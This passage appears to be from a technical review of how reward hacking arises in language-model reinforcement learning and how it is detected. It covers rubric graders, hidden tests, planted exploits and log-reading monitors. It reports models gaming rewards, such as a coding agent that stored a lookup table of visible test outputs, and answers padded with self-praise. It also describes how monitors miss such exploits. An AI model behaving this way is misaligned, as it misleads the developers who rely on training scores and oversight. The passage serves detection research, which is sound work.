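Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI made a similar comparison with current models in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer medical and scientific questions. Each question came with a rubric, a weighted list of criteria for a good answer, and a second language model, the grader, decided which criteria the answer met. For each subject, the researchers did one training run with a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and another with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B.

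Every 25 steps, a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded answers to 300 test questions with the same rubrics. The researchers took the criteria that the training grader credited for the first time since the previous check, and defined the exploitation rate as the share of these, by weight, that all three judges rejected.

| Training grader | Medical questions | Science questions |
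|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

A rise in undeserved credit is better evidence of learned exploitation than its level, because a careless grader gives some undeserved credit from the start, even if the model has learned nothing about the grader's weaknesses. Under the weak grader, the training reward kept climbing almost to the end of each run, even though the panel's score had already peaked.

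The results were similar on an outside test, HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. The medical model trained with the weak grader rose to 29.3 percent at step 200 and slipped to 27.7 percent by step 450, while the one trained with the strong grader reached 31.9 percent and stayed there. A drop this small could be partly chance, since the test had 1,000 questions and Mahmoud and colleagues used only one seed per setting. But the exploitation rate rose by about the same amount when they repeated the medical run with the weak grader on models of 14 and 32 billion parameters.

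The panel is also fallible. The researchers compared each judge's verdicts with those of human experts, using a score that balances both kinds of error. The panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3, and the strong training grader scored just over 80. The weak grader scored clearly lower, at 74.5 and 76.3. By this test, the panel was no more accurate than the strong grader, so some of the 15 to 28 percent of credits that the panel rejected may have been deserved. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), which takes a more favourable view of error-prone graders, also cautions that agreement with a stronger grader does not prove that a verdict is correct.

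In the medical run with the strong grader, the panel of three judges preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's on 85.8 percent of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4 percent when it didn't. Training had made the answers more complete but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90 percent of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, and very little penalised mistakes or padding. A panel using the rubric could expose the grader's errors but, like the reward, missed what the rubric left out.

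Mahmoud and colleagues also tested a signal that needs no outside judge. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then calculated how much less probability it assigned to the same answers without the rubric. This difference shrinks as the model learns to write such answers without seeing the rubric. The signal's best point came within 100 steps of the panel's peak in all four main runs, so a developer could use it to decide when to stop training. But it cannot reveal a flaw in the rubric, because it is based on answers written with that rubric in view.

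### Hidden tests, and gaps without an exploit

When a system writes programs, the held-out measure can be a second set of tests. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large tasks, ranging from a parser for a common data format to an operating system kernel. The visible tests check one feature at a time. The hidden tests combine features that the specification requires, and a reference program passes both sets. The agents repeatedly revised their programs to pass more visible tests, but were not trained on these tasks.

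Nearly all the agents got near-perfect visible scores, but their hidden scores varied widely. The gap between the two scores tended to be larger on bigger tasks. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program, although individual tasks varied widely around this trend.

One agent, asked to write a C compiler, produced a genuine one that passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the hidden ones. The agent later ran an existing compiler to get the correct output for each visible test, and stored these outputs in a 2,900-line table. The new program passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search software kept this program because it used only the visible score. Only the hidden tests showed that the sharp rise in the visible score came from a useless program.

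Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, an agent built each feature separately and the features failed to work together. One database program with this problem passed all the visible tests but only 35 percent of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues count any program that scores higher on the visible tests than on the hidden ones as reward hacking, but an unfinished program is not necessarily an exploit. They also tested a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision and without using their tests. It scored 97.8 percent on the visible tests and 83.3 percent on the hidden ones. The hidden score was lower mainly because the compiler accepted invalid programs, which its developers' own tests had never covered.

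*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) shows that a gap between the training reward and the true score can look similar whether or not it comes from an exploit. Models had to explain why a set of access rules allowed or blocked a request, and the researchers could calculate exactly which reasons mattered. One flawed grader rewarded any explanation that included enough reasons to settle the decision, so the model padded its answers with irrelevant ones. The training reward ended at 0.94, while the true score fell from 0.73 to 0.67. Another grader checked only whether the explanation stated the right decision. The models could already do that, so the training reward reached 1.00 almost at once and the model learned nothing in 137 of the 150 training steps. The true score ended at 0.71.

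The final gap was 0.27 with padding and 0.29 without an exploit. The two cases were easier to tell apart by the fall in the true score or by the number of reasons given, which rose only under graders that encouraged padding. But the held-out score doesn't always fall. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) describes models rewarded only for the format of their answers to mathematics problems. They used the right format 97 percent of the time, and their accuracy still rose from 18 percent to between 22 and 26 percent. Rewarding correct answers raised accuracy to 44 percent.

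### What makes a held-out measure useful

As with Poolside's benchmarks, a held-out measure can reveal an exploit only if it does not share the flaw the exploit depends on. Using a different model as judge is not enough if both judges apply the same incomplete rubric. Researchers who plant a flaw in the first judge, as Wang and colleagues did, can leave it out of the second. Developers who don't know the flaw have to vary the judge, the scoring rules and the test material, and hope that one of these changes removes it.

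The held-out measure must also stay close to the training task. Otherwise a gap between the reward and the measure may be only a side effect of training that involves no exploit, as it may have been at DeepSeek. An earlier study by Zhao and colleagues had agents speed up small GPU programs, then measured the speed of whole training jobs that used them. In 73.8 percent of cases, the small program became faster but the whole job did not. Some of these gains may have been real but too small to affect the whole job.

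How often to check depends on how fast an exploit can spread. The climb in the earlier S-curve example took 44 steps. Checking every 25 steps, as in Scale's study, would sample that climb at least once, but checking every 100 steps would miss it more often than not. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) checks every 20 steps and tracks the two overall scores and the share of criteria that the training judge accepts but a stronger judge rejects.

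### How many test items a 5-point gap requires

Frequent checks are of little use if each is too noisy to show the gap. The standard formula for the number of test items is

items needed = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance per item / gap²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 percent when there is no gap, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap that exists. If a model passes about 70 percent of items, the variance of one pass-or-fail result is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Miller (2024) explains how to find the variance of the difference between two scores in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. If the scores come from different items, this variance is the sum of their individual variances. It is usually smaller when they come from the same items, because the scores then tend to rise and fall together.

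| Comparison | Variance per item | Items needed for a 5-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Two checkpoints (saved copies of the model), different items | 0.42 | about 1,320 for each |
| Two checkpoints, same items, correlation 0.5 | 0.21 | about 660 |
| Two checkpoints, same items, correlation 0.8 | 0.084 | about 265 |
| Two graders, same answers | 0.0875 | about 275 |

The last row assumes that the training grader accepts 75 percent of answers and the held-out judge accepts 70 percent, with 7 percent accepted only by the grader and 2 percent only by the judge. Having both grade the same answers is efficient because they agree on most of them, and matching verdicts cancel out when one acceptance rate is subtracted from the other.

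Many evaluations are smaller than this. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) compared methods on the same 150 questions and found a typical standard error of 2.6 points. It concludes that the comparison could detect differences of five or six points, but the stricter standard used here requires a difference of about 7.3. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) shows that a common mistake with three popular tools for planning sample sizes halves the number of items they recommend.

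Related items add less information than independent ones. Miller found that the true standard error on a reading test, where many questions concern the same passage, was about three times the simple estimate. Reaching the precision implied by the simple estimate would take about nine times as many questions. The hidden tests of a single program have the same problem, since one faulty component can cause many of them to fail. SpecBench has an average of 93 hidden tests per task, but its database task has only 11, so each test there is worth about 9 points. The very large gaps in SpecBench are easy to see, but a 5-point gap on one task would be impossible to establish.

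### Why developers don't simply train on the better measure

When a held-out measure is exact and cheap, developers can use it as the reward, which leaves no gap between the two to look for. In Arunkumar and colleagues' experiment, training on the exact score raised it from 0.73 to 0.87. But most measures that are better than the training reward cost too much to use on every rollout. Scale's medical runs produced about a million answers (12,519 questions, 16 answers to each, five passes through the data). Having three judges grade them all would take about 3 million calls to the most advanced models. Having the same judges grade 300 answers at each of 20 checkpoints takes 18,000 calls.

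An imperfect measure also loses its independence once a model trains on it, which may have happened to the Qwen team's monitor. A judge that misses one exploit in five still reveals 80 percent of the gap as a held-out measure, but if it supplies the reward, training favours the exploits it misses. Laidlaw and colleagues met this problem when they used a large reward model as the true reward for a language model. In their other environments they had trained on the true reward for comparison, but they did not do so here because they found that enough optimisation could hack the reward model too. Pan and colleagues expect that their anomaly detectors could also be hacked if developers include them in the training objective.

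Developers can still improve the reward by adding some of what the held-out measure tests, as long as they hold back other test items. Zhao and colleagues did this by adding tests of combined features to the visible set. The gap between visible and hidden test scores fell from 35 to 9 points on the database task but grew by 25 points on the C compiler task. The researchers could measure both changes because they had kept the original hidden tests from the agents.

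## Experiments with planted exploits, and detectors tested on them

When an exploit arises by accident, researchers rarely know which rollouts contain it or when it began to spread. They can know both if they plant the exploit themselves, for example by adding a secret reward bonus for using one word. Software can then search every rollout for that word and plot the share that contain it. Researchers can use this curve to date the onset by whatever rule they choose, then measure how early or late a detector's warning comes and count the exploits it misses. To count false alarms, they also need runs without an exploit.

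### A secret reward for one word

Prime Intellect had a language model with 1 billion parameters write stories about an ancient forest. Each run secretly rewarded a different word and lasted 100 steps, with 128 answers per step. The word "whisper" was already in 84 percent of stories before training. The other five words started lower:

| Rewarded word | Stories with the word before training | Steps until half of stories had it | Implied growth *s* per step | Chance that a starting batch has no example |
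|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 | 0.22 | almost 0 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 | 0.23 | 13% |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 | 0.12 | 55% |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 | 0.13 | 67% |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | more than 100 | 0.06 | 81% |

The last two columns are calculations from Prime Intellect's figures. On the simple S-curve, *s* is the rise in the word's log-odds divided by the number of steps. For "midnight", the log-odds rose from −4.14 to 0 in 18 steps, or 0.23 per step. "Tuesday" had reached 47.7 percent when its run ended at step 100, which gives an *s* of 0.06.

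If the simple S-curve were right, all five words would have about the same *s*. The two most common words do, but the rarer ones grew much more slowly. With *s* at 0.23 per step, "copper" would have reached half the stories in 25 steps instead of 45, and "Tuesday" in 28.

Chance explains part of the delay, since a batch without the word cannot reinforce it, but the expected wait for a first example is only about three steps for "copper" and five for "Tuesday". The slower growth law that Rad and colleagues derived for GRPO fits better than the simple S-curve. Its one constant should be the same for every word, and the values from the five runs differ by a factor of less than 2, compared with 3.6 for the S-curve. This supports the earlier suspicion that the S-curve understates how long a rare exploit stays hidden.

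The test is rough, with only one run per word. The starting frequencies are all multiples of 1 in 640, which suggests that Prime Intellect counted words in 640 stories and found "Tuesday" in only one. If so, the word's true frequency could be several times higher or lower. But sampling error can't plausibly explain the simple S-curve's poor fit. To fit a growth rate of 0.23, "copper" would have had to start at about 0.003 percent, and at that frequency two of 640 sampled stories would contain it only about once in 5,000 tries.

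Some words also fit the story more easily than others. Rewarding "copper" hardly changed the rest of the vocabulary, because forests in stories can contain copper keys and copper-coloured leaves. Rewarding "Tuesday" changed the stories themselves, and "iron" became 20 percentage points more common. The use of "Tuesday" may therefore have grown slowly partly because the word is hard to fit in.

Prime Intellect concludes that no exploit is too rare for a model to learn. The experiment supports this only for words the model already used occasionally, and even "Tuesday" appeared in fewer than half of the stories when training stopped.

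In a second set of runs, the secret word was "silver" and the model also earned reward for following visible writing rules, such as using no commas. The training reward was a weighted average of the two:

training reward = (1 − *w*) × visible score + *w* × (1 if the answer contains "silver", otherwise 0)

The difficulty of the visible task affected how soon the word spread:

| How the visible score worked | Visible score during training | Steps until half of answers had "silver" |
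|---|---|---|
| Answer must pass every check | Stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Only the easiest check counts | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
| Answer must pass any one check | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
| Average of all checks | Rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average of seven checks | Rose from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

"Silver" spread fastest when the model could not improve its visible score, either because the task was impossible or because the score was already perfect. In those runs, the exploit caused the entire rise in training reward, so it would have been easy to see. When the visible score could still improve, the exploit took longer to spread, and its effect on the reward was mixed with that of legitimate progress. A rise in reward after progress on a task has stopped therefore deserves particular attention.

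Small differences in these step counts mean little, since Prime Intellect did not repeat the runs with different seeds. In another experiment, the model took 64 steps to learn the exploit with no added instruction. It took 41 steps when told not to write about metals, perhaps because mentioning metals made "silver" more likely, and 51 when told it could optimise for any scoring pattern. In a model with 3 billion parameters, the instruction against metals again sped up learning, from 66 steps to 53, but the model with explicit permission did not learn the exploit within 100 steps.

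### Variance as a signal

In Prime Intellect's runs, the variance of the hidden reward peaked within two steps of "silver" reaching half of the answers, too late for an early warning.

An alarm could instead go off while the variance is still rising. The variance reaches half its maximum when 14.6 percent of answers, or about 19 of the 128, contain the word. At a growth rate of 0.23 per step, that is about eight steps before the word reaches 50 percent. But with that many answers already containing the word, anyone able to calculate the hidden variance could simply count them.

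Developers see only the variance of the combined reward. If the word appears independently of the visible score, it adds *w*²*p*(1 − *p*) to that variance. Suppose *w* is 0.2 and the visible score has a standard deviation of 0.2. The visible part then contributes 0.0256, and the word adds 0.005 (20 percent) at a prevalence of 14.6 percent and 0.01 (39 percent) at the peak. With 128 answers, the sampling error of the variance is about 12 percent of its value, so the 20 percent increase could easily be noise. The 39 percent increase would be noticeable, but too late to be a forecast.

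Learning without an exploit raises the variance in the same way. Sun and colleagues' model went from solving almost none of its factory puzzles to solving nearly all of them, so the variance of its pass-or-fail reward must also have peaked when it was solving about half. A detector based on variance would have raised a false alarm.

### Biased judges and a rule for dating onset

A secret word is an artificial flaw, but automated judges do have preferences of this general kind, for instance for certain phrases or for answers that praise themselves. Wang and colleagues built a training environment called CHERRL to plant such preferences. A clean judge scores each answer from 0 to 1 against a written rubric, and a biased judge looks for one planted habit:

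training reward = clean score + 0.5 × (1 if the answer shows the habit, otherwise 0)

Both judges used a language model with 27 billion parameters, and the model in training had 4 billion. The four planted habits were using certain words, adding blessing phrases, praising one's own answer and following a fixed format. Wang and colleagues tried each habit on two datasets, VerInstruct for instruction following and HealthBench for medical questions, which gave eight settings with one main run each.

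To date the onset, they used a rule with two thresholds:

1. At each step, calculate the gap, which is the average training reward minus the average clean score.
2. Among answers with a training reward of at least 0.99, calculate the share that show the habit, using fixed text-matching rules.
3. Average both numbers over five neighbouring steps.
4. Find the first step at which the gap and the share both reach their thresholds.
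5. Repeat this for 12 pairs of thresholds, with gaps of 0.08, 0.10 or 0.12 and shares of 15, 20, 25 or 30 percent. The most frequent result is the reference onset, and the earliest and latest results give a range.

The training reward differs from the clean score only by the bonus, so the gap used in this rule is always half the share of answers that earn the bonus. A gap of 0.10 means that 20 percent of answers earn it. Errors by the clean judge cancel out, which makes the date more reliable. But the gap can grow without the clean score falling, so the rule shows when a habit has spread, whether or not the answers have become worse.

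The share in step 2 shows why it helps to inspect high-scoring answers. An answer without the habit needs a clean score of 0.99 to enter the top group, while one with the habit needs only 0.49. The top group therefore fills with exploits while they are still uncommon overall.

Six of the eight settings produced an exploit. The table gives their onsets, along with the dates from two detectors that Wang and colleagues tested on the logs:

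| Dataset and planted habit | Reference onset | Range across thresholds | Log-reading agent | Fixed monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, blessing phrases | 68 | 68–79 | 75 | No warning |
| HealthBench, certain words | 91 | 91–95 | 86 | No warning |
| VerInstruct, certain words | 116 | 115–161 | 132 | 169 |
| VerInstruct, format | 301 | 301–443 | 383 | 283 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 454 | No warning |
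| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 482 | 332 |
| VerInstruct, blessing phrases | No exploit | – | Not reported | Not reported |
| HealthBench, format | No exploit | – | Not reported | Not reported |

Wang and colleagues think the last two habits were too rare in their settings for the model to discover during the run. They link the timing of the other six to how often each habit appeared in good answers early in training. The two self-praise habits were much less common in successful answers than in unsuccessful ones, and took more than 450 steps to become established. Habits about equally common in both groups took between 68 and 116 steps, possibly because training for quality spread them along with the good answers. Six runs are too few to establish the pattern, but it gives one reason why frequency alone does not predict onset.

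How fast the habits spread varied as widely as when they began. On HealthBench, answers with the planted words went from 20 to 60 percent in 18 steps, which raised the training reward by 0.2. The format habit on VerInstruct took 140 steps to go from 20 to 30 percent and raised the reward by only 0.05. A developer could see the HealthBench rise as a jump but would probably take the VerInstruct rise for slow, ordinary progress. The format may have been hard for the model to produce, since it succeeded only 66 percent of the time when directly asked, compared with at least 95 percent for the other habits.

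The size of the bonus had surprisingly little effect on how fast the habit spread. The HealthBench words took 29 steps to go from 20 to 60 percent with a bonus of 0.3, and 20 steps with a bonus of 1.0. The basic replicator equation predicts that the habit would spread more than three times as fast with the larger bonus. The much smaller difference fits GRPO, which is largely insensitive to the size of rewards.

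Because the speed varies so much, the choice of onset rule can matter more than the quality of a detector. Deng and colleagues date onset from the first step at which half of rollouts contain the exploit. On an S-curve with *s* = 0.1, this rule puts onset 14 steps later than a 20 percent threshold would. For the slow format habit, moving the threshold from 20 to 30 percent changes the date by 140 steps. A claim that a detector gives 40 steps of warning therefore means little unless the onset rule is stated.

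### What happened to the models' other scores

Wang and colleagues compared the exploiting models with models trained on the clean score alone. On IFBench, a test of instruction following, the clean-trained model scored 33.3 and the three models that had learned exploits on VerInstruct scored between 23.7 and 27.3. On HealthBench, the clean-trained model scored 47.4 and the exploiting models scored 36.1, 43.2 and 44.4.

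The starting model had scored 42.8 on HealthBench, so two of the three exploiting models still improved slightly. A developer with no clean run for comparison would have seen modest progress and might have missed how much improvement the exploit had prevented.

General benchmarks were even less reliable as a warning. On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers, the model that had learned self-praise on VerInstruct scored 10.5, above the starting model (10.3) and the clean-trained one (8.5), even though it had the worst IFBench score of all. Wang and colleagues suspect that Arena-Hard's judge rewards some of the same habits. WritingBench scores fell from 4.5 to between 3.3 and 4.0 for the exploiting models, but they also fell for the clean-trained models, to 4.4 and 4.1.

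### Detectors that read the training log

Wang and colleagues also built a language-model agent that searches a run's log for an exploit and estimates when it began. The agent can read the prompts, answers, rubrics and training rewards, but not the clean scores or the bonuses. In its successful searches, it compares answers from early and late in training and guesses which pattern has spread. It then counts how often that pattern appears at several training steps and searches the period of fastest growth more closely.

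The best version found an exploit in all six runs, with a total dating error of 120 steps. The slow format habit accounts for 82 of those steps, though the agent's date for it was within the range that the different thresholds allow. The other five errors were between 4 and 16 steps. A detector that always named the same step would have a total error of at least 964 steps, so the agent clearly got timing information from the logs.

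A simpler monitor missed three of the six exploits, all on HealthBench. It read three answers, with the model's reasoning, at each of 16 evenly spaced steps, and judged each step separately. Sampling too few answers is unlikely to be the main reason for the misses, because the habits were widespread by the end of training. A friendly closing phrase looks normal in a single medical answer and becomes suspicious only when it appears in far more answers than before. The monitor missed the same three runs when it was also shown the training reward. It cost about 0.3 cents per run and the agent about 5 cents, so cost is hardly a reason to prefer the monitor.

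General-purpose coding agents given the same logs also raised a warning in all six runs, but they dated the exploits less accurately. Some of these hits look accidental. One agent dated the format exploit 180 steps too early because it noticed padding in the layout. Another dated a self-praise exploit 302 steps too early because the answers had become longer. Each counts as a hit because an exploit did appear later in the run, but the same reasoning in a clean run would have produced a false alarm.

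Wang and colleagues do not report running any detector on the two clean runs, which had no exploit, so the experiment gives no false alarm rate. A program that flagged every log would miss no exploits, just like the agent, though it could not date them as the agent did. Even testing a detector on both clean runs would have given only weak evidence, because one that raises false alarms in half of all clean runs would still have a one in four chance of raising none in these two.

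The agent could also examine the end of each run, where the habit was obvious, and work backwards. Its dates therefore show how well it can reconstruct an onset afterwards. A monitor used during training has only the log so far, so its warning might come much later than those dates.

### Warnings before an exploit is common

Two other groups looked for signs of an exploit while it was still rare. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained models on programming problems graded by a test program with three planted flaws. A solution could pass by returning an object that compares as equal to anything, by ending the program early, or by adding a file that changes how the tests run. They used a complete set of tests as the held-out measure. The main model had 14 billion parameters.

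At regular points in training, the researchers showed the model a fixed set of solutions that passed the flawed tests but failed the complete ones. They asked the model whether each solution was correct, whether a limited test would accept it, and how it could pass without solving the problem. Two other language models graded the replies. The warning score was the share of solutions for which the model did well on all three questions.

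This score passed 0.35 near step 124, about 40 steps before the exploit rate reached 25 percent in two consecutive checks, near step 164. Beigi and colleagues call the 0.35 threshold descriptive because they chose it to summarise these runs and did not set it in advance as an alarm.

A comparison of checkpoints with similar current exploit rates is more convincing, because it shows that the warning score gave information that counting exploits did not. Among checkpoints where fewer than 5 percent of solutions were exploits, the exploit rate 20 steps later was 5 percent if the score was low and 37 percent if it was high.

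The share of solutions that passed the complete tests peaked at 49 percent near step 100 and then fell to 12 percent, while the share that passed the flawed tests rose to 86 percent. The decline began well before the official onset, partly because the model was writing more solutions that satisfied the flawed tests but only some of the complete ones. A developer who could run the complete tests would have had a warning at about the same time without questioning the model.

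The warning score can also stay high after a model has mostly stopped using an exploit. At step 180, Beigi and colleagues switched one copy of the model to a reward based on the complete tests. Exploits fell from 40 percent of solutions to 3 percent, but the score stayed near 0.73. It would have been a false alarm for current exploits, but it did indicate a continuing risk. When the flawed reward returned after 80 steps, exploits reached 25 percent again in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. The score apparently measures whether a model understands an exploit, rather than whether it is using one.

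EleutherAI tried to estimate the probability of an exploit directly. Its researchers trained one copy of a model, the donor, to write exploits, and used the donor's reasoning as a starting point for the model under study. If that model then completed an exploit, they multiplied the result by how likely it was to have begun with that reasoning by itself:

estimated exploit rate = average of (1 if the attempt is an exploit, otherwise 0) × (probability of the opening under the model / probability under the donor)

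Suppose the borrowed openings lead to an exploit one time in five, but the model is a million times less likely than the donor to write them. The estimate is then 0.2 × 0.000001, or one in 5 million. In principle, this method can measure behaviour too rare to find by ordinary sampling.

The early estimates were between 100 and 100,000 times too low. At checkpoint 15, the true rate was 0.45 percent and the estimate was 0.000005 percent. Later estimates exceeded 100 percent, which is impossible for a probability. The method missed many early exploits because they didn't start with reasoning about cheating. At checkpoint 15, 62.5 percent of the exploits had no word such as "cheat" or "bypass" in their reasoning, compared with 17 percent at checkpoint 44. A model seems to find many exploits by accident before it pursues them deliberately.

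The trend in the estimates was more useful than their size. EleutherAI used the trend to predict which types of exploit would later exceed a rate of 10 percent. The AUROC was 0.90 with data up to about step 5 and 1.00 by about step 14. The test had 6 positive cases and 10 negative ones, so 0.90 means the method correctly ranked 54 of the 60 pairs of one positive and one negative case.

The researchers warn that this prediction task was too easy. Eight of the ten negative cases came from models trained on other material and only two from the exploit-trained model, so the method mainly had to distinguish a model that was being taught exploits from models that were not. The training also used supervised learning, in which the model copies given answers, instead of reinforcement learning. A developer would need to predict which of many similar reinforcement learning runs will discover an exploit,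 and EleutherAI did not test that.

### A study that counts false alarms

Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, report a count of false alarms, which the CHERRL test lacks. They ran detectors on 2,156 episodes from 15 environments, including Atari games and simulated robots. Some environments had planted flaws, while others were standard games and control tasks. Experts had labelled 21.3 percent of the episodes as reward hacking.

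The detectors had a precision of 78.4 percent, meaning that this share of their warnings was correct, and a recall, or detection rate, of 81.7 percent. From these figures we can reconstruct the approximate counts:

| | Warning | No warning |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit | 375 hits | 84 misses |
| No exploit | 103 false alarms | 1,594 correct silences |

The critical success index is 375 / (375 + 84 + 103), or 67 percent, compared with 23 percent for Finley's tornado forecasts. About 6 percent of honest episodes set off a false alarm. The paper elsewhere mentions an overall false positive rate of 18 percent, which does not match these counts. The counts refer to single episodes, so even a 6 percent rate would produce many false alarms in a run with thousands of episodes.

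The results are weaker evidence about the stress test in the title than they seem. An earlier version of the study by Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, reports the same precision and recall for a set of six detectors, with no stress test. Two of the most important detectors compare the reward with a known true objective, and removing either one lowered the combined F1 score from 0.80 to about 0.76. The figures therefore show how well a developer could detect reward hacking with a good held-out measure. Detection from the reward curve alone would be worse.

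One of the six detectors looks for unusual statistics in an episode's rewards, including sudden changes of more than three standard deviations. On the category of exploits it was designed for, it had a precision of 72.1 percent and a recall of 74.8 percent, both the lowest of the six. Removing it hardly changed the detectors' combined result.

Akter and colleagues also classified how reward hacking emerged over training. It grew gradually in 67 percent of cases, appeared suddenly in 24 percent and came and went in the other 9 percent. The classification is based on how likely an episode was to contain hacking, so it does not measure how often the reward jumped. But if behaviour changes suddenly in about a quarter of cases, an alarm that responds only to sudden changes will miss many exploits.

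The researchers examined 50 false alarms and 50 misses by hand. Legitimate exploration caused 42 percent of the false alarms. In one, a simulated running robot tried moving backwards, which looked abnormal but eventually improved energy efficiency by 12 percent. Another 28 percent came from noisy rewards, and 18 percent from agents performing badly. Of the misses, 38 percent were exploits whose reward stayed too close to the true objective to cross the threshold, 26 percent were new kinds of exploit, and 22 percent developed too slowly.

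Some of the labels are disputable. The paper's example of a correct warning is a Breakout agent that tunnelled through the bricks and kept the ball bouncing, supposedly scoring points without progressing through the level. But players score in Breakout by breaking bricks, which also clears the level, so it is hard to see how the agent could do one without the other. As with DeepMind's tunnelling agent, the label depends on what the researchers decided the game was for.

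### How detectors cope with unfamiliar exploits

The stress test, which Akter and colleagues used on language models, measures how a score changes when software rewrites an answer. Some rewrites change the format, for example by turning paragraphs into bullet points or removing headers, and others paraphrase or condense the content. If *F* is the average loss of score from changing the format and *C* the average loss from changing the content, the test calculates *F* / (*F* + *C*) and gives a warning above about 0.6. For one honest summary, *F* was 0.08 and *C* was 0.15, which gives 0.35 and no warning.

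A second experiment used 1,200 labelled answers and combined the stress test with two other detectors. The paper gives overall precision as 74.2 percent in some places and 71.7 percent in others, and recall as 78.6 or 75.2 percent. The stress test alone found 76 percent of the exploits based on format. The researchers then constructed exploits that don't depend on format, such as invented citations, confident falsehoods and agreement with whatever the user believes. The stress test found only 12 to 18 percent of these.

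Adding a detector that tracks the correlation between the judge's scores and human ratings raised recall on these exploits to more than 70 percent. But that detector needs human ratings, a held-out measure. Without such a measure, the test mainly found the kind of exploit it was designed to find.

Detectors for games and simulated robots had a similar problem. When Akter and colleagues calibrated them on one type of environment and used them on another, F1 fell from about 0.8 to between 0.64 and 0.72. The detector that flags scores outside the normal range declined most, because the normal range differs between environments. A developer setting a score ceiling for a new task faces the same difficulty.

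The other detectors have been tested on even less variety. Wang's agent correctly identified several planted habits without being told what they were, which is an advantage over a search for a known word. But every planted habit left a visible trace in the text of the answers. By contrast, the Poolside agent's final code could look like a good repair, and only the commands it used to get the code revealed the exploit. Beigi and colleagues questioned their model about examples of flaws they already knew, and EleutherAI's donor model needed examples of the exploits it was meant to help predict.

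Planted exploits are still the best way to test a specific claim, such as whether a rarer exploit takes longer to appear or whether a larger bonus makes an exploit spread faster. They can also show that a detector fails, since one that misses a simple planted exploit is unlikely to find a subtle one. Success on simple, known exploits is much weaker evidence that a detector will find an unknown one. In a stronger test, which none of these experiments used, one team would plant unfamiliar exploits in some runs and leave others clean, including some with sudden legitimate gains. A second team would then apply the detector without knowing how many runs contained an exploit or what kind.

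## Watching videos and reading transcripts of what the system did

A reward curve can show that a system's behaviour has changed, but somebody has to look at recorded rollouts to learn what the system is now doing. The blinking platforms in Q\*bert and the copied repairs at Poolside were easy to recognise once people looked.

Recordings can also show what led a system to an exploit. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes a coding agent that tried to reproduce a bug reported in 2019 in the program jq. The test machine had a newer version of jq without the bug, so the agent inferred that somebody had already fixed it and went looking for the fix. Scores would not have shown that the newer version prompted the search.

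### What the software saves

Many developers build their training environments with Gymnasium, a free software library. Gymnasium's guide *Recording Agents* says that a ten-second video sometimes reveals problems that people miss after hours with reward plots. By default, Gymnasium's recording code saves a video of each episode whose number is a perfect cube (0, 1, 8, 27 and so on up to 729), and then of every thousandth episode. The videos are therefore most frequent at the start of training, when the system still acts almost at random.

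Recording one video per thousand episodes can easily miss an exploit that is still rare. In the earlier S-curve example, the exploit grew from 0.1 to 10 percent of rollouts in 47 training steps. At 512 rollouts per step, that is about 24,000 rollouts, of which about 530 contain the exploit. Saving every thousandth rollout gives 24 videos, and the chance that none of them shows the exploit is nearly 60 percent.

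The guide suggests recording video every 100 to 1,000 episodes during training, keeping statistics such as return and length for every episode, and adding triggers that save interesting episodes. A trigger that depends only on the episode's number can't select for unusual returns, since the return isn't known until the episode ends. The software can instead hold the images in memory and save them if the return is unusual. Isaac Lab's *Recording video clips during training* explains that this robot-training software saves clips at regular intervals, but only if the user turns video on.

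A picture alone may not settle what happened, so it helps to log three other things:

- **The reward at each step** shows which moment of the video earned the reward.
- **The simulator's state**, such as the position and speed of every object, lets a reviewer replay the scene from another angle.
- **Contact forces** show whether two objects really touched.

The recorder in ManiSkill, a toolkit for simulated robots, saves the reward and the simulator's state by default. For coding agents, the equivalent records are commands, file changes and network requests. Adams and colleagues began logging network requests at Poolside, and found that simple improvements to their reviewing tools helped people discover many more failures.

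### How many rollouts to watch

If a share *p* of rollouts contains an exploit, a random rollout lacks it with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* random rollouts all lack it with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Therefore:

chance of seeing the exploit at least once = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

| Prevalence of the exploit | 30 rollouts | 300 rollouts | 3,000 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3% | 26% | 95% |
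| 1% | 26% | 95% | almost 100% |
| 10% | 96% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

If an exploit appears in a fraction *p* of rollouts, a reviewer needs to watch about 3/*p* random rollouts to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. A reviewer who finds no exploit in 300 random rollouts can be fairly confident that it appears in less than 1 percent of them overall, but not that it never appears.

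The formula holds only if the reviewer recognises every exploit in the rollouts they check. If reviewers overlook half of them at random, the effective prevalence is *p*/2, and the chance of finding an exploit that occurs in 1 percent of rollouts by checking 300 of them falls from 95 to 78 percent.

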